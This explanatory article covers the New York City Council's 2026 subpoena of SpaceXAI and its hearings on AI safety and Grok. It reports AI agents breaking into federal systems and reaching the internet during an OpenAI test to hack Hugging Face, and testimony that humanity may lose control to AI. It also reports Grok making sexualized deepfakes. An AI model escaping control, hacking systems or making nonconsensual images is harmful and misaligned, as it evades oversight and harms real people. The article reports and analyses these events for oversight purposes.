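# The New York City Council's subpoena of SpaceXAI over Grok

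## Who are the New York City Council and SpaceXAI, and what is a subpoena?

On September 28, 2026, the New York City Council issued a subpoena, a formal order to testify, to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. The Council wanted sworn answers about AI safety. SpaceXAI sent nobody to the hearing on October 5. It agreed to testify only after the Council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), citing CNBC. A SpaceXAI manager testified on October 16. Speaker Julie Menin, who leads the Council, called that testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

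### The Council and its Speaker

The New York City Council is the city's legislature, with 51 members, each elected by one district. They pass local laws, vote on the city budget, decide many land-use questions and oversee the agencies that run city services such as policing and garbage collection. Those agencies answer to the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026. The mayor does not sit on the Council, but he can veto its bills, and two-thirds of the members can override his veto. Laws passed by the state legislature in Albany and the US Congress take precedence over city laws.

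Council members elect a Speaker from among themselves. The Speaker assigns committee seats and largely decides what comes to a vote, so any major Council investigation needs the Speaker's support.

Most of the Council's questioning happens in committees, and most witnesses come from city government. In August 2026, for example, the New York City Council (2026) announced a hearing on street safety that Menin would lead with three committee chairs. City agencies were to testify, alongside transportation experts, advocates and members of the public. Rarely, all 51 members hold a hearing together as the Committee of the Whole. Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that the October 5 hearing on AI took that form. On October 16 the Council returned to its usual committee format, and SpaceXAI faced the Speaker and the Committee on Technology, a standing committee that Council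 Member Carmen De La Rosa chairs.

The Council had considered the city's own use of AI before it subpoenaed SpaceXAI. In October 2024 Menin, then an ordinary member, questioned the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about how agencies use AI tools. The office did not want to write rules on fair and responsible use because it worried that they would go out of date. Menin told the officials she found this "shocking", according to the transcript on citymeetings.nyc (2024). In November 2025 the Council voted for oversight and transparency requirements covering the city's use of AI (New York City Council, *NYC Council Approves Legislation to Create Legal Framework for City’s Gender-Motivated Violence*, 2025).

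Both of those efforts concerned the city's own conduct. City agencies are fairly easy to get as witnesses because the Council votes on their budgets every year and their officials need the members' goodwill. Even so, agencies sometimes don't attend. The New York City Police Department skipped a series of oversight hearings in 2023, and several members urged then-Speaker Adrienne Adams to compel its testimony. City & State (2026) reported that the Council under Adams never did. An out-of-state AI developer has no city budget to protect, so if it declines to testify, the Council has little leverage besides publicity and the subpoena.

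Menin is a Manhattan Democrat and a lawyer who once practiced healthcare regulation. Before voters elected her to the Council in 2021, she led the city's consumer protection agency, its media and entertainment office and its 2020 census operation. The consumer agency, then called the Department of Consumer Affairs, could subpoena businesses. In a January 2026 interview, The New York Editorial Board's *Julie Menin on Leading the City Council, Working with Mayor Mamdani* (2026), she said the agency had used this power under her against for-profit colleges, debt collectors and Santander Bank. She also said she had cut fines by about a third for violations that hurt no consumer, such as a wrong word on a sign, and had been tougher on firms that preyed on their customers.

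In the same interview, Menin said it had always struck her that the Council "never utilized its subpoena power against bad actors". "Never" was probably too strong, since her spokesperson, Henry Robins, told City & State in August that the Council had used the power "on rare occasions", and the magazine reported that earlier Councils used it sparingly. *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reported that the order to SpaceXAI was the first of Menin's speakership. It came eight months after she told a room of journalists that she meant to make the Council less reactive.

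Menin's years at Consumer Affairs explain why she chose a subpoena, but the Council used this one to collect information for laws it might write, which is a legislature's ordinary reason for asking questions. Stan, quoting CNBC, reports that Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, wrote in the letter to SpaceXAI that the investigation would assess whether risks to safety, privacy and the economy "warrant immediate legislative action". A consumer agency subpoenas a business because it suspects the business of cheating people, and in January Menin also talked about companies that flout laws the Council has already passed. For this investigation, the Council did not need to accuse SpaceXAI of breaking any existing rule.

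### SpaceXAI and Grok

SpaceXAI is the AI business of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. It began in 2023 as a separate company, xAI. Musk said at the time that he wanted a "truth seeking" AI with a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune (2026).

SpaceXAI took its present form through two mergers between Musk's companies. First xAI acquired the parent of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, effective March 28, 2025. Then SpaceX acquired xAI, effective February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to investors before it sold shares to the public, gives both dates. The second merger put Grok, X and the Starlink satellite internet service in one company, Fortune (2026) reported. Press accounts of the New York dispute use "SpaceX" and "SpaceXAI" more or less interchangeably for the party that the Council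 subpoenaed, and the name xAI still appears in lawsuits.

SpaceX went public in June 2026. In its June 3 filing, it offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, or about $75 billion. It also disclosed that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, mostly through a class of stock that carries ten votes a share. Outside shareholders could therefore do little if they disliked how the company treated the Council. In May, the city comptroller, Mark Levine, and the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, had objected to the reported plans for this voting structure in a joint letter with the head of California's public pension fund (NYC Comptroller, 2026). They wrote as investors of public workers' retirement money, and their letter had no connection with the Council's later inquiry.

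The AI business is the part of SpaceX that loses money. Semafor found in the prospectus that the arm containing X and Grok lost $1.2 billion in the previous year, while the satellite arm made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion.

Grok is a chatbot and image generator that responds to users' questions and instructions with text or pictures. It is built into X and can draw on posts there as people write them, so it can respond to events of the same day. SpaceX told investors that Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users as of March 31, 2026. It also said that access to X let Grok give the "most objective" answers, but this was a sales pitch to investors. The image generator has caused the company the most trouble. Some countries blocked Grok after it produced sexualized deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, and complaints of this kind took up part of the October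 16 hearing.

Some federal agencies, including the Pentagon, also use Grok's models, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Bot Mutiny also reported that xAI had told a federal appeals court that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict. The company made that statement while asking the court to pause a lawsuit by the NAACP, the civil rights organization, over gas turbines that power its computing sites. Because xAI had an incentive to make Grok sound indispensable, the statement is better evidence that the military uses Grok than of how much depends on it. De La Rosa told CNBC that the spread of Musk's technology in Washington made it more important for the company to answer questions about privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protection.

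Public records show little of this business taking place in New York. SpaceX is a Texas corporation with its head office at Starbase, Texas. The AI business is based in Palo Alto, California, and is expanding its computing sites in Memphis, Tennessee, according to CoStar, a company that tracks commercial property. It is less clear whether the AI business has staff or offices in New York City. Its known ties to the city are looser. New Yorkers can use Grok, and SpaceX applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, which has its headquarters in Manhattan. These ties have some legal significance because a state court's power to give orders to an out-of-state company depends partly on what that company does in the state.

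### What a subpoena does

A subpoena is a formal order to testify or hand over documents, and a court can enforce it. The word comes from the Latin for "under penalty".

A subpoena for testimony requires a witness to appear at a set time and place and answer questions. A company has to send a person to testify on its behalf. Bot Mutiny reported that the Council's subpoena called for Musk or another representative of the AI business. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior manager of global government affairs, eventually appeared. A subpoena for documents, or *subpoena duces tecum*, requires the recipient to produce records such as emails, contracts or test results.

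A live witness can explain events, and the questioner can follow up on vague answers. But the witness may not know the answers, and a company allowed to choose its own representative can send someone without first-hand knowledge. Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of the firing of a former employee who says he lost his job for raising safety concerns, BKReader reported. Records avoid this problem because they preserve what people wrote at the time, but investigators have to know what to ask for. The subpoena that SpaceXAI ignored on October 5 was for testimony.

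A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury, whether they were subpoenaed or came voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all testified under oath on October 5, and the Council had not subpoenaed any of them when they agreed to appear.

The consequences of ignoring a subpoena depend on who issued it. Many subpoenas come from lawsuits, where a judge, a clerk or a lawyer in the case issues them with the court's authority. A person who ignores one of these may be in contempt, which is disobedience of a court or its order, and a judge can punish it with a fine or jail. The Council's order to SpaceXAI was a non-judicial subpoena, meaning that it came from a body other than a court, in this case a legislature with investigative powers under the city's charter. Ignoring it breaks a legal duty but is not yet contempt of court, because no court has ordered the witness to do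 anything. The Council must first ask a judge to intervene, and it does so in the New York State Supreme Court, which despite its name is the state's main trial court, not its highest court.

Suppose part of a parking garage collapses and a Council committee sends the owner a letter inviting her to answer questions at a hearing. She can ignore the letter without breaking any rule, though she may look bad in the newspapers.

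The Council then subpoenas her for a hearing the following week. She now has a legal duty to attend, unless she persuades a court to cancel the subpoena. If she doesn't attend, the police won't come for her. The Council has to go to a judge and show that it had the authority to call her and that its questions relate to its work. She can dispute this in court, and she might win.

If she loses, the judge orders her to appear. The committee's questions are the same ones it asked in its first letter, but if she doesn't appear this time, she is defying a court, and the judge can fine her or jail her until she agrees to testify.

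SpaceXAI did not appear before the Council despite a subpoena. It agreed to testify after the Council said it would seek a judge's order, but before the Council had done so.

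## Why did the Council call AI companies to testify?

A researcher quit Anthropic and warned that the AI industry could lose control of its technology. About a week later, Menin called the AI companies to testify. By then, several industry leaders had said that they, too, wanted AI development to slow down.

### The run-up in September

Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he left Anthropic in early September 2026, he said that AI labs were gambling with human lives (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He was little known until he announced his departure in a series of social media posts that drew worldwide attention, according to an Associated Press report (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as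 did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk. Musk's company was the only one of the five to stay away from the Council's hearing.

Other researchers had already left AI companies with complaints. Alex Turner published an essay in July about why he had quit Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the Council did not call a hearing over it. The difference in September was probably that the executives agreed. It is harder for politicians to dismiss a worried former employee whose old boss partly agrees with him. The executives did not slow down, however, and Izaguirre noted that a coordinated slowdown faced several obstacles.

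The public was also reading about AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) described a string of incidents in which agents broke into systems, including some at federal agencies. In another incident, agents reached the open internet during an internal test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers.

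The New York City Council announced its hearing on September 16. WNYC's *Artificial intelligence apocalypse alarms NYC Council*, a radio segment from about that time, attributed Menin's decision to convene all the members to fears of an "AI apocalypse". Menin gave her own reasons in a September 28 news release. According to The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026), she cited warnings from whistleblowers and AI executives, and reports that rogue agents had hacked government databases or tried to.

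The warnings explain the Council's decision better than the government break-ins do. Chen relied on a New York Times report for the federal agencies, and it was published on September 25, nine days after the Council announced the hearing. The report strengthened Menin's case for a hearing she had already called. Earlier incidents may have influenced the decision more.

Menin and her colleagues also doubted that Washington would act. President Donald Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement that set out voluntary steps for the companies and largely left them to police themselves, Izaguirre reported. Congress had done little. Council Member Carl Wilson, who sponsored one of the bills before the hearing, told his colleagues that they could not wait for Washington. The state government was more active, and Governor Kathy Hochul had moved to impose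 reporting and transparency standards on AI companies. Izaguirre observed that a governor's power over AI is limited because the technology crosses state lines, and a city's power is even more limited for the same reason.

Menin did not want the city to look hostile to the industry. She said in an interview for *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) that the Council was "not in any way looking to stifle innovation". The article described a city that still wanted to be the "AI capital of the world".

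### The letters to five companies

Between September 15 and 17, Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and asked them to take part in the hearing.

Beyond safety, privacy and the economy, the Council's letter to SpaceXAI named cybersecurity, consumers and businesses as areas of concern. Stan reported that Menin also wanted the companies to comment under oath on the Council's proposed bills. That request was more unusual, because companies normally comment on bills through lobbyists and written statements, not sworn testimony.

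Meta accepted without any threat and said a senior leader would attend. Its reasons are unclear. It may have had less to lose than the others, because the former employees who testified had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, not Meta.

By the Council's deadline of Friday, September 25, Google and Anthropic had declined to testify and OpenAI had not agreed to. Menin authorized subpoenas for all the companies except Meta, and the Council planned to start serving them at 9 a.m. on Monday. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify, and Anthropic agreed late that night.

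This account comes from the Council, and it makes Menin look effective. The dates still support her account of Google and Anthropic, which reversed their refusals over one weekend while a subpoena was on its way. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, which may only have been slow to reply.

A company can want national AI rules and still not want an employee to answer a city council's questions under oath. That may explain why Anthropic refused, even though its chief executive had just called for a slowdown and the company had said that advanced AI needed regulation. A single hostile exchange can be widely reported, and a sworn answer can be used later in a lawsuit. The companies also had reason to wonder how many other cities would send similar letters if this one worked.

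### The October 5 hearing

The hearing at City Hall was the Council's first Committee of the Whole since 2022. It lasted ten hours and eight minutes, and 106 people spoke, council members included, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive run by a civic technology group whose director was himself a witness. Menin led the hearing with De La Rosa. The witness list included officials from the city's technology, cybersecurity, consumer protection and emergency management offices, but most of the press coverage went to seven people from the AI industry. The posts of the company witnesses come from Chen, who got them from the Speaker's office. (Chen's article has Alice Friend working on "emergency tech", presumably a slip for "emerging tech".)

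| Witness | Post | How the witness came to testify |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Company agreed after a subpoena threat |
| Morgan Dwyer | Head of policy development and operations at OpenAI | Company agreed after a subpoena threat |
| Alice Friend | Global director of AI and emerging tech policy at Google | Company agreed after a subpoena threat |
| Shane Cahill | Director of AI policy and legislation at Meta | Company accepted the first request |
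| Jacob Coxon | Former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Volunteered and came in person |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI researcher, now head of the AI Futures Project | Subpoenaed, testified remotely |
| Alex Turner | Former Google DeepMind researcher | Subpoenaed, testified remotely |

Menin had written to the heads of the companies, but none of them came. Three of the four company witnesses work on policy. The fourth, Graham, works more closely with the technology, because his red team attacks its own company's systems to find out what they can be made to do.

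The Council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, although both were probably willing to testify. Turner had already criticized Google in a public essay. Former employees of technology companies have often signed confidentiality agreements, and a legal order to testify can give them some protection if the company objects. Menin also invited other current and former employees of the companies to come forward, on the record or in confidence.

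#### How large is the risk?

Coxon told the Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

Menin asked each company witness to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer answered "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer said OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could keep the model under control. Menin called this response "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage mattered less than the commitment to safety.

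None of the four gave Menin a number for the risks. Cahill said he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Menin told him it was "troubling at best" that the companies could not quantify risks this serious.

Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged. Nobody has an accepted method for calculating the chance that AI escapes human control. Coxon and Turner both worked at leading laboratories, yet one puts the chance above a half and the other at a third. Their figures are sincere judgments that show how worried the two men are, not measurements. A figure from Dwyer, backed by OpenAI's lawyers, would also have been a judgment.

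Still, Menin had a point. If even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and OpenAI does not know the chance, then OpenAI is relying entirely on the "extremely strong case" that Dwyer described, and it decides for itself whether that case is strong enough. It would be more useful to ask what the case consists of for the models OpenAI is training now, and who outside the company has checked it, than to ask about percentages. Given Cahill's answer, the Council could also ask Meta for a copy of its framework for quantifying the risk, if it has one.

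#### Can the companies keep control of their systems?

Coxon said that AI companies have a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later, which works for a photo-sharing app but not for technology this powerful. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that employees no longer check it very carefully. Few people now dispute that AI writes most of the code. The claim about checking is more serious, because unchecked code is one way an error, or something an AI system did on purpose, could get into the next system.

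Kokotajlo testified that the laboratories are poor, and getting worse, at spotting misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. He warned that their safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". He gave the example of the Hugging Face hack, saying, "It took days for OpenAI to find out."

That is the most useful evidence the former employees gave, because the Council can check it against OpenAI's records of when its agents reached the internet and when its staff noticed. Kokotajlo's broader claim is harder to assess because he left OpenAI in 2024 and was describing its current methods from the outside, whereas Coxon had been at Anthropic until the month before.

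Turner testified that he had tried to stop a deal between Google and the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing the proposals, he said. He also criticized Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body. Turner had opposed the deal and lost, and Google might describe the decision differently. If his account is right, Google did not wait for its own internal review to finish, which matters for how much weight the Council should give any company's promise to review itself.

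The companies' witnesses told the Council that safety was their main concern. Dwyer said that OpenAI takes its responsibility very seriously. Graham said that AI was powerful enough for mistakes to have "real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust", and that companies had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks. The former employees, Coxon and Kokotajlo, held similar views on this, but they think the science is falling behind development, while Graham described it as work that a responsible company can do as it continues building.

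#### Benefits, China and regulation

The companies' witnesses also said that AI already improves people's daily lives, and Dwyer said that it can help scientists develop new cancer treatments. If that is right, a rule that keeps a useful system out of the city would do some harm, including to sick people. Dwyer also told the members that OpenAI shared their aim of spreading the benefits widely. Coxon agreed that AI could have tremendous upsides but questioned whether anyone would get to enjoy them without more transparency and stronger safeguards.

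People who favor fast development often argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will build the same technology first. BKReader noted that Trump had again described AI as a contest with China about a week before the hearing. Kokotajlo granted that China might one day do something that puts Americans' lives at risk, but said this was no reason to let American companies do it first. An American lead would make people safer if American developers could control what they built, but Kokotajlo had just testified that he doubts they can.

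Although the companies had been reluctant to attend, they said they were open to some of the Council's ideas for regulation, including outside approval for AI systems and rewards for whistleblowers. Graham said that Anthropic, which had declined to come ten days earlier, welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a part to play in developing it. But almost any company can welcome "smart regulation" and still call a particular bill unwise.

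Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked the four companies which guardrail they would fight hardest against, and why, according to his office's press release (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). The question was clever because a company that answered honestly would reveal which rule would constrain it most. That rule might also be a bad one, so the company's reason would matter as much as its choice.

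Some witnesses, including Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, urged members to address the harms that AI already causes New Yorkers (EPIC, 2026). A city has more experience with such problems than with the risk of human extinction, and members can investigate them without first deciding whether Coxon or Dwyer is right about the future.

### Was the hearing the first of its kind?

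The city said it was the first "in the nation, and world" to hold such a hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026).

The claim is false if taken broadly. Altman testified under oath about the dangers of AI before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The New York State Senate held a hearing on high-risk uses of AI on January 15, 2026, less than nine months before the Council's. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026), by the senator who chairs the technology committee, lists a full panel of industry representatives at that hearing. The Council also held a hearing on AI in October 2024, but it covered only the city's use of AI.

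A week earlier, the Council had made a more careful claim, saying that the testimony on October 5 would be the first that major AI firms had given publicly under oath since the recent reports of incidents involving their models, Stan reported. That is probably true, but it covers a short period. October 5 may also have been the first time a city legislature questioned several of the largest AI developers under oath about catastrophic risk, which would be a real first, though a much narrower one than the city claimed.

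## What did the subpoena order, and how did SpaceXAI respond?

The Council ordered SpaceXAI to testify at the October 5 hearing, but the company sent nobody. It testified on October 16, 18 days after the subpoena and about a month after Menin first wrote to the company.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| September 15–17 | Menin writes to the five AI companies | |
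| September 25 | The Council's deadline passes with no answer from SpaceXAI | 8 to 10 |
| September 28 | The Council subpoenas SpaceXAI | 3 |
| October 5 | SpaceXAI misses the hearing, and Menin says the Council will go to court | 7 |
| October 13 | The Council announces that SpaceXAI has agreed to testify | 8 |
| October 16 | SpaceXAI testifies | 3 |

The Council announced SpaceXAI's agreement on October 13, eight days after the missed hearing. Only four full working days fell in between because of the Columbus Day weekend. SpaceXAI may have agreed somewhat before the announcement, so the standoff may have been shorter than eight days.

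### What the Council demanded

Menin and Ejebe, the Council's general counsel, issued the subpoena to both Musk and SpaceX's AI business, according to CNBC reporting that Bot Mutiny relayed. Stan and The Riverdale Press mention only the company. Musk did not have to appear himself, because the Council would accept another representative. Bot Mutiny's phrase "a subpoena to Elon Musk" is accurate but a little misleading, since it could suggest that the Council insisted on questioning him.

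Naming Musk still helped the Council by drawing more attention to the dispute than an order to a corporate division would have. It may also have given the Council more leverage if the case reached a judge, because judges can fine companies but can jail only individuals.

SpaceXAI benefited from choosing its own witness, a manager who handles relations with governments. When the Council subpoenaed the former researchers Kokotajlo and Turner, neither could send a colleague instead. The Council could have asked SpaceXAI for someone who works on Grok's safeguards, though it may not have known whom to ask for.

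Press accounts describe an order to testify and mention no demand for documents. A demand for records would have given SpaceXAI more to object to, and a week is a short time to collect a company's internal safety tests. If Menin mainly wanted the company to appear alongside its competitors on October 5, an order to testify was the simpler choice. The Council could also follow up in writing, and after the October 16 hearing De La Rosa said the committee had letters ready, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

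The Council described the subjects of its investigation in a letter from Menin and Ejebe, which CNBC reported on September 28. The letter probably came with the subpoena, given the date of CNBC's story and the fact that the general counsel helped write the letter. However, Bot Mutiny calls it the Council's "original letter", which could mean Menin's first request in mid-September.

The letter listed risks ranging from public safety to privacy and the economy, which could cover almost any question about an AI company. The passage CNBC quoted does not mention Grok or the sexualized images that council members later asked about. Such a broad description suits a legislature that has not decided what laws it wants, but it did little to help SpaceXAI prepare a witness.

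The Council's proposed laws were more specific. Menin wanted the companies' views on ten AI bills, which the Council had published on September 25. Chen reported that under the main bill, a business could not sell or deploy an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it and it had a "kill switch" that a person could operate. SpaceXAI had ten days to study the bills before the hearing it missed, and three weeks before the one it attended.

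The Council also warned SpaceXAI that it could face penalties or other punishment under city laws and regulations if it did not comply. Press accounts of the warning do not specify an amount or a law. In its September 28 news release, the Council said it might ask the New York State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena.

It is unclear how the Council served, or formally delivered, the subpoena. The Council had planned to start serving subpoenas at 9 a.m. on September 28, and Tissera published the news about SpaceXAI just after noon. Someone could have handed the papers to an employee at SpaceX's head office in Texas, or a lawyer for the company could have agreed to accept them by email. The method can matter in court because a company can challenge a subpoena that was not properly served. For a company based outside New York, the place of delivery can matter too. But SpaceXAI replied to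 the subpoena, so it could not plausibly have claimed to know nothing about it.

### Did SpaceXAI answer the Council?

Press accounts seem to conflict on whether SpaceXAI responded to the Council. Stan and The Riverdale Press reported that it had not. A week later, Chen reported that it had, citing a spokesperson for Menin.

Both accounts are probably right, because they concern different requests. SpaceXAI did not answer Menin's mid-September letter, so the Council subpoenaed the company. It answered the subpoena within a week, before Chen's article appeared at 4 a.m. on October 5.

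Chen did not report what SpaceXAI said in its reply. The spokesperson said only that the company would "likely" not send anyone, so SpaceXAI probably had not flatly refused. It may have objected to the subpoena, asked for another date or left its plans vague.

Because of this gap in the record, it is unclear whether SpaceXAI backed down when it testified on October 16. It did if it had earlier refused outright, but if it had asked for more time, the later date was partly a matter of scheduling. Nearly everything public about the exchange comes from the Council, which would have had little reason to publicize a request for more time. But SpaceXAI could have corrected an unfair account, and SpaceX did not respond when CNBC asked for comment on October 13.

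### The empty seat on October 5

The spokesperson's comment shows that Menin's office expected the absence. Menin called it a "direct violation of the subpoena", CNBC reported, and she announced that the Council planned to go to court.

On the known facts, Menin was right that SpaceXAI had disobeyed the subpoena. The Council had ordered the company to send a representative that day, and nobody came. SpaceXAI would have had a good excuse if the Council had agreed to a later date, but then Menin probably would not have accused it of a violation. The company could also have asked a court to cancel the subpoena before the hearing, but there is no report that it did.

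SpaceXAI could still have argued that the subpoena was invalid, for example because the Council lacked the power to summon the company or because Menin had not followed the Council's own rules in issuing it. Only a judge could have settled that dispute. Menin's statement was an accusation from one side, though a fairly strong one.

Her remark about going to court went further than the Council's September 28 release, which said the Council "may" seek enforcement. By October 5, the Council said it planned to do so.

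Neither Chen nor Bot Mutiny reported why the company stayed away. Short notice would be a weak explanation, because all five companies had received Menin's first letter at about the same time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic committed to the hearing only a day before the Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, and all three sent someone.

The lawsuits against SpaceXAI may be a better explanation. CNBC reported a growing number of suits over pornographic deepfakes of real people that users had made with Grok's image generator. Plaintiffs could use anything a SpaceXAI witness told the Council about those images. But this would have been a reason to avoid any hearing, and SpaceXAI testified 11 days later. The company may also have doubted that the Council would go to court.

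### The agreement and the second hearing

On Tuesday, October 13, the Council announced that SpaceXAI would testify at 10 a.m. that Friday. Menin said the company had agreed after the Council said it planned to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. She repeated her complaint about the first hearing: "Conspicuously absent was SpaceXAI, which is unacceptable." CNBC's report that day did not say who would represent the company or whether Musk would attend.

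Under the new arrangement, SpaceXAI would testify 11 days later than the Council had first ordered, and before the Committee on Technology and the Speaker instead of all 51 members. It also avoided testifying alongside its competitors, whose answers members could have compared with its own on the spot. The change had a drawback for the company, because the October 16 hearing was largely about SpaceXAI, whereas four companies had shared the questions and bad publicity on October 5.

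The company sent Castillo Madrid and not Musk, which the terms of the subpoena allowed. Menin's objection afterward was to the testimony.

The Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI before the company missed the earlier hearing, but some coverage of the October 16 hearing mentions these events in reverse order. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reported that SpaceX testified after "not attending the last one and being subpoenaed", and BKReader also mentioned the missed hearing first. This order could suggest that the Council issued the subpoena because SpaceXAI had missed the hearing. There is no sign that the Council issued a second subpoena for October 16. SpaceXAI seems to have come by agreement, under the threat of a court case over the first subpoena.

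### Did the Council file a case?

The Council probably never petitioned a judge to enforce the subpoena. In its October 13 announcement, the Council said it had intended to seek court enforcement, which would be odd wording if it had already filed a case. Neither BKReader nor The Riverdale Press mentioned a petition when they covered the October 16 hearing. The Council's lawyers also had only four working days to prepare one, which makes a filing less likely.

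Menin's October 16 statement, however, is weak evidence that a court case was already under way. She credited the company's appearance to the subpoena and "the threat of continued legal action", and the word "continued" could refer to an existing case. But a subpoena is itself a legal step, so the phrase could also mean a petition that would have come next. That reading fits better with what the Council said three days earlier. A search of the court's records for a case between the Council and SpaceXAI would be better evidence than either phrase.

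It is also unclear whether the Council formally withdrew the subpoena. CNBC's October 13 report left open whether the Council would drop its plan to go to court, and later coverage by BKReader and The Riverdale Press does not mention a withdrawal. The question probably mattered much less in practice after Castillo Madrid testified on October 16. The Council had ordered the company to send one representative to one hearing, so a judge would have had little reason to order SpaceXAI to appear again under the same subpoena.

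## What was said about Grok at the October 16 hearing?

SpaceXAI's witness told the Council that the company was focused on safety. A former engineer said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he worked there. Menin said she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and the company's witness did not explain how that was possible.

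Menin believed the engineer. She had good reason to doubt the company's assurances about images, because Grok has a long public record of failures with them. The engineer's account of life inside the company is harder to judge because it rests mostly on his word, and SpaceXAI has said almost nothing in reply.

### Gabriela Castillo Madrid

Castillo Madrid testified by video, according to Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026), a Spanish-language report from the news agency EFE. Her job is to deal with governments, and nothing in her title suggests that she builds or tests Grok. *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026) gave her title on the morning of the hearing, before questioning began.

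Press accounts include only a few of Castillo Madrid's words, and most of those come from the Council. The phrase "strict controls" appears in the Council's news release, in its description of a question Menin asked her, as The Riverdale Press reported. The company's claim to be focused on safety comes from Menin's closing remarks, in which she rejected it. Castillo Madrid may have given a fuller explanation of Grok's safeguards, but neither the Council nor the reporters repeated one.

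The claim of "strict controls" is hard to test without that explanation. A company can refuse certain requests, check pictures before users see them, or suspend people who abuse the tool. A company that relied only on suspensions could still call its controls strict, but they would not protect the first victim.

### Menin's image of herself

Menin told Castillo Madrid about the image and asked how Grok could have made it with strict controls in place. Castillo Madrid answered that the safety team "could look into that specific instance". BKReader reported that she did not directly address the images.

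It is unclear whether anyone else watched Menin make the image. BKReader wrote that she gave a demonstration during the hearing, while The Riverdale Press and Calibre800 reported only that she described making it. If she made the image beforehand, the evidence is her statement and any copy she kept. Her statement is easy to believe either way because many other people have reported the same thing, and there is no sign that SpaceXAI disputed it.

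Menin also said that Grok had offered her options to make the image more sexual, according to Calibre800. That would be worse for the company than the image, because a safeguard can miss a request by accident, but somebody at the company decided that the tool should offer users further options. The tool may suggest variations on every picture automatically, and it is possible that nobody at SpaceXAI intended these. Castillo Madrid's colleagues could find out fairly quickly whether that is what happened.

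Menin had consented to a picture of herself, but Grok presumably could not identify who was asking. A stranger with a photograph of her might well have gotten the same result, though her test did not establish that. "Sexualized" can mean anything from a bikini to explicit sex, and it is unclear from accounts of the hearing where Menin's image fell in that range.

One image shows that the controls failed once, but not how often they fail. The rate matters because Grok has 117 million monthly users. Suppose that one in a thousand of them asks for a sexualized image of a real person in a given month, and that the controls stop 95% of those requests. Both rates are invented, but they would leave 5,850 images a month. SpaceXAI could then truthfully say that it blocks nearly all such requests while still failing thousands of people.

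### Devin Kim

Kim joined xAI, as the company was then called, in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He says the company fired him in September 2025. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI.

His figure of three employees out of 200, or 1.5%, is the easiest of his claims to check, because SpaceXAI knows who worked for it and on what. "Safety training" most likely means training Grok to behave safely, in which case the count leaves out people who moderate posts on X or protect the company's computers. The figure also describes a period that ended more than a year before the hearing, and SpaceXAI may have hired a large safety team since then. If it had, Castillo Madrid could have said so at the hearing, but no account reports that she did.

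Calibre800 reported that Kim also testified that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. The report does not make clear whether he meant nudes of consenting adults, invented adults, or real people who had not consented. Many businesses allow sexual pictures of consenting adults, and a picture of an invented adult exposes no real person. Applying the same rule to photographs of real people without their consent would largely explain the complaints against Grok.

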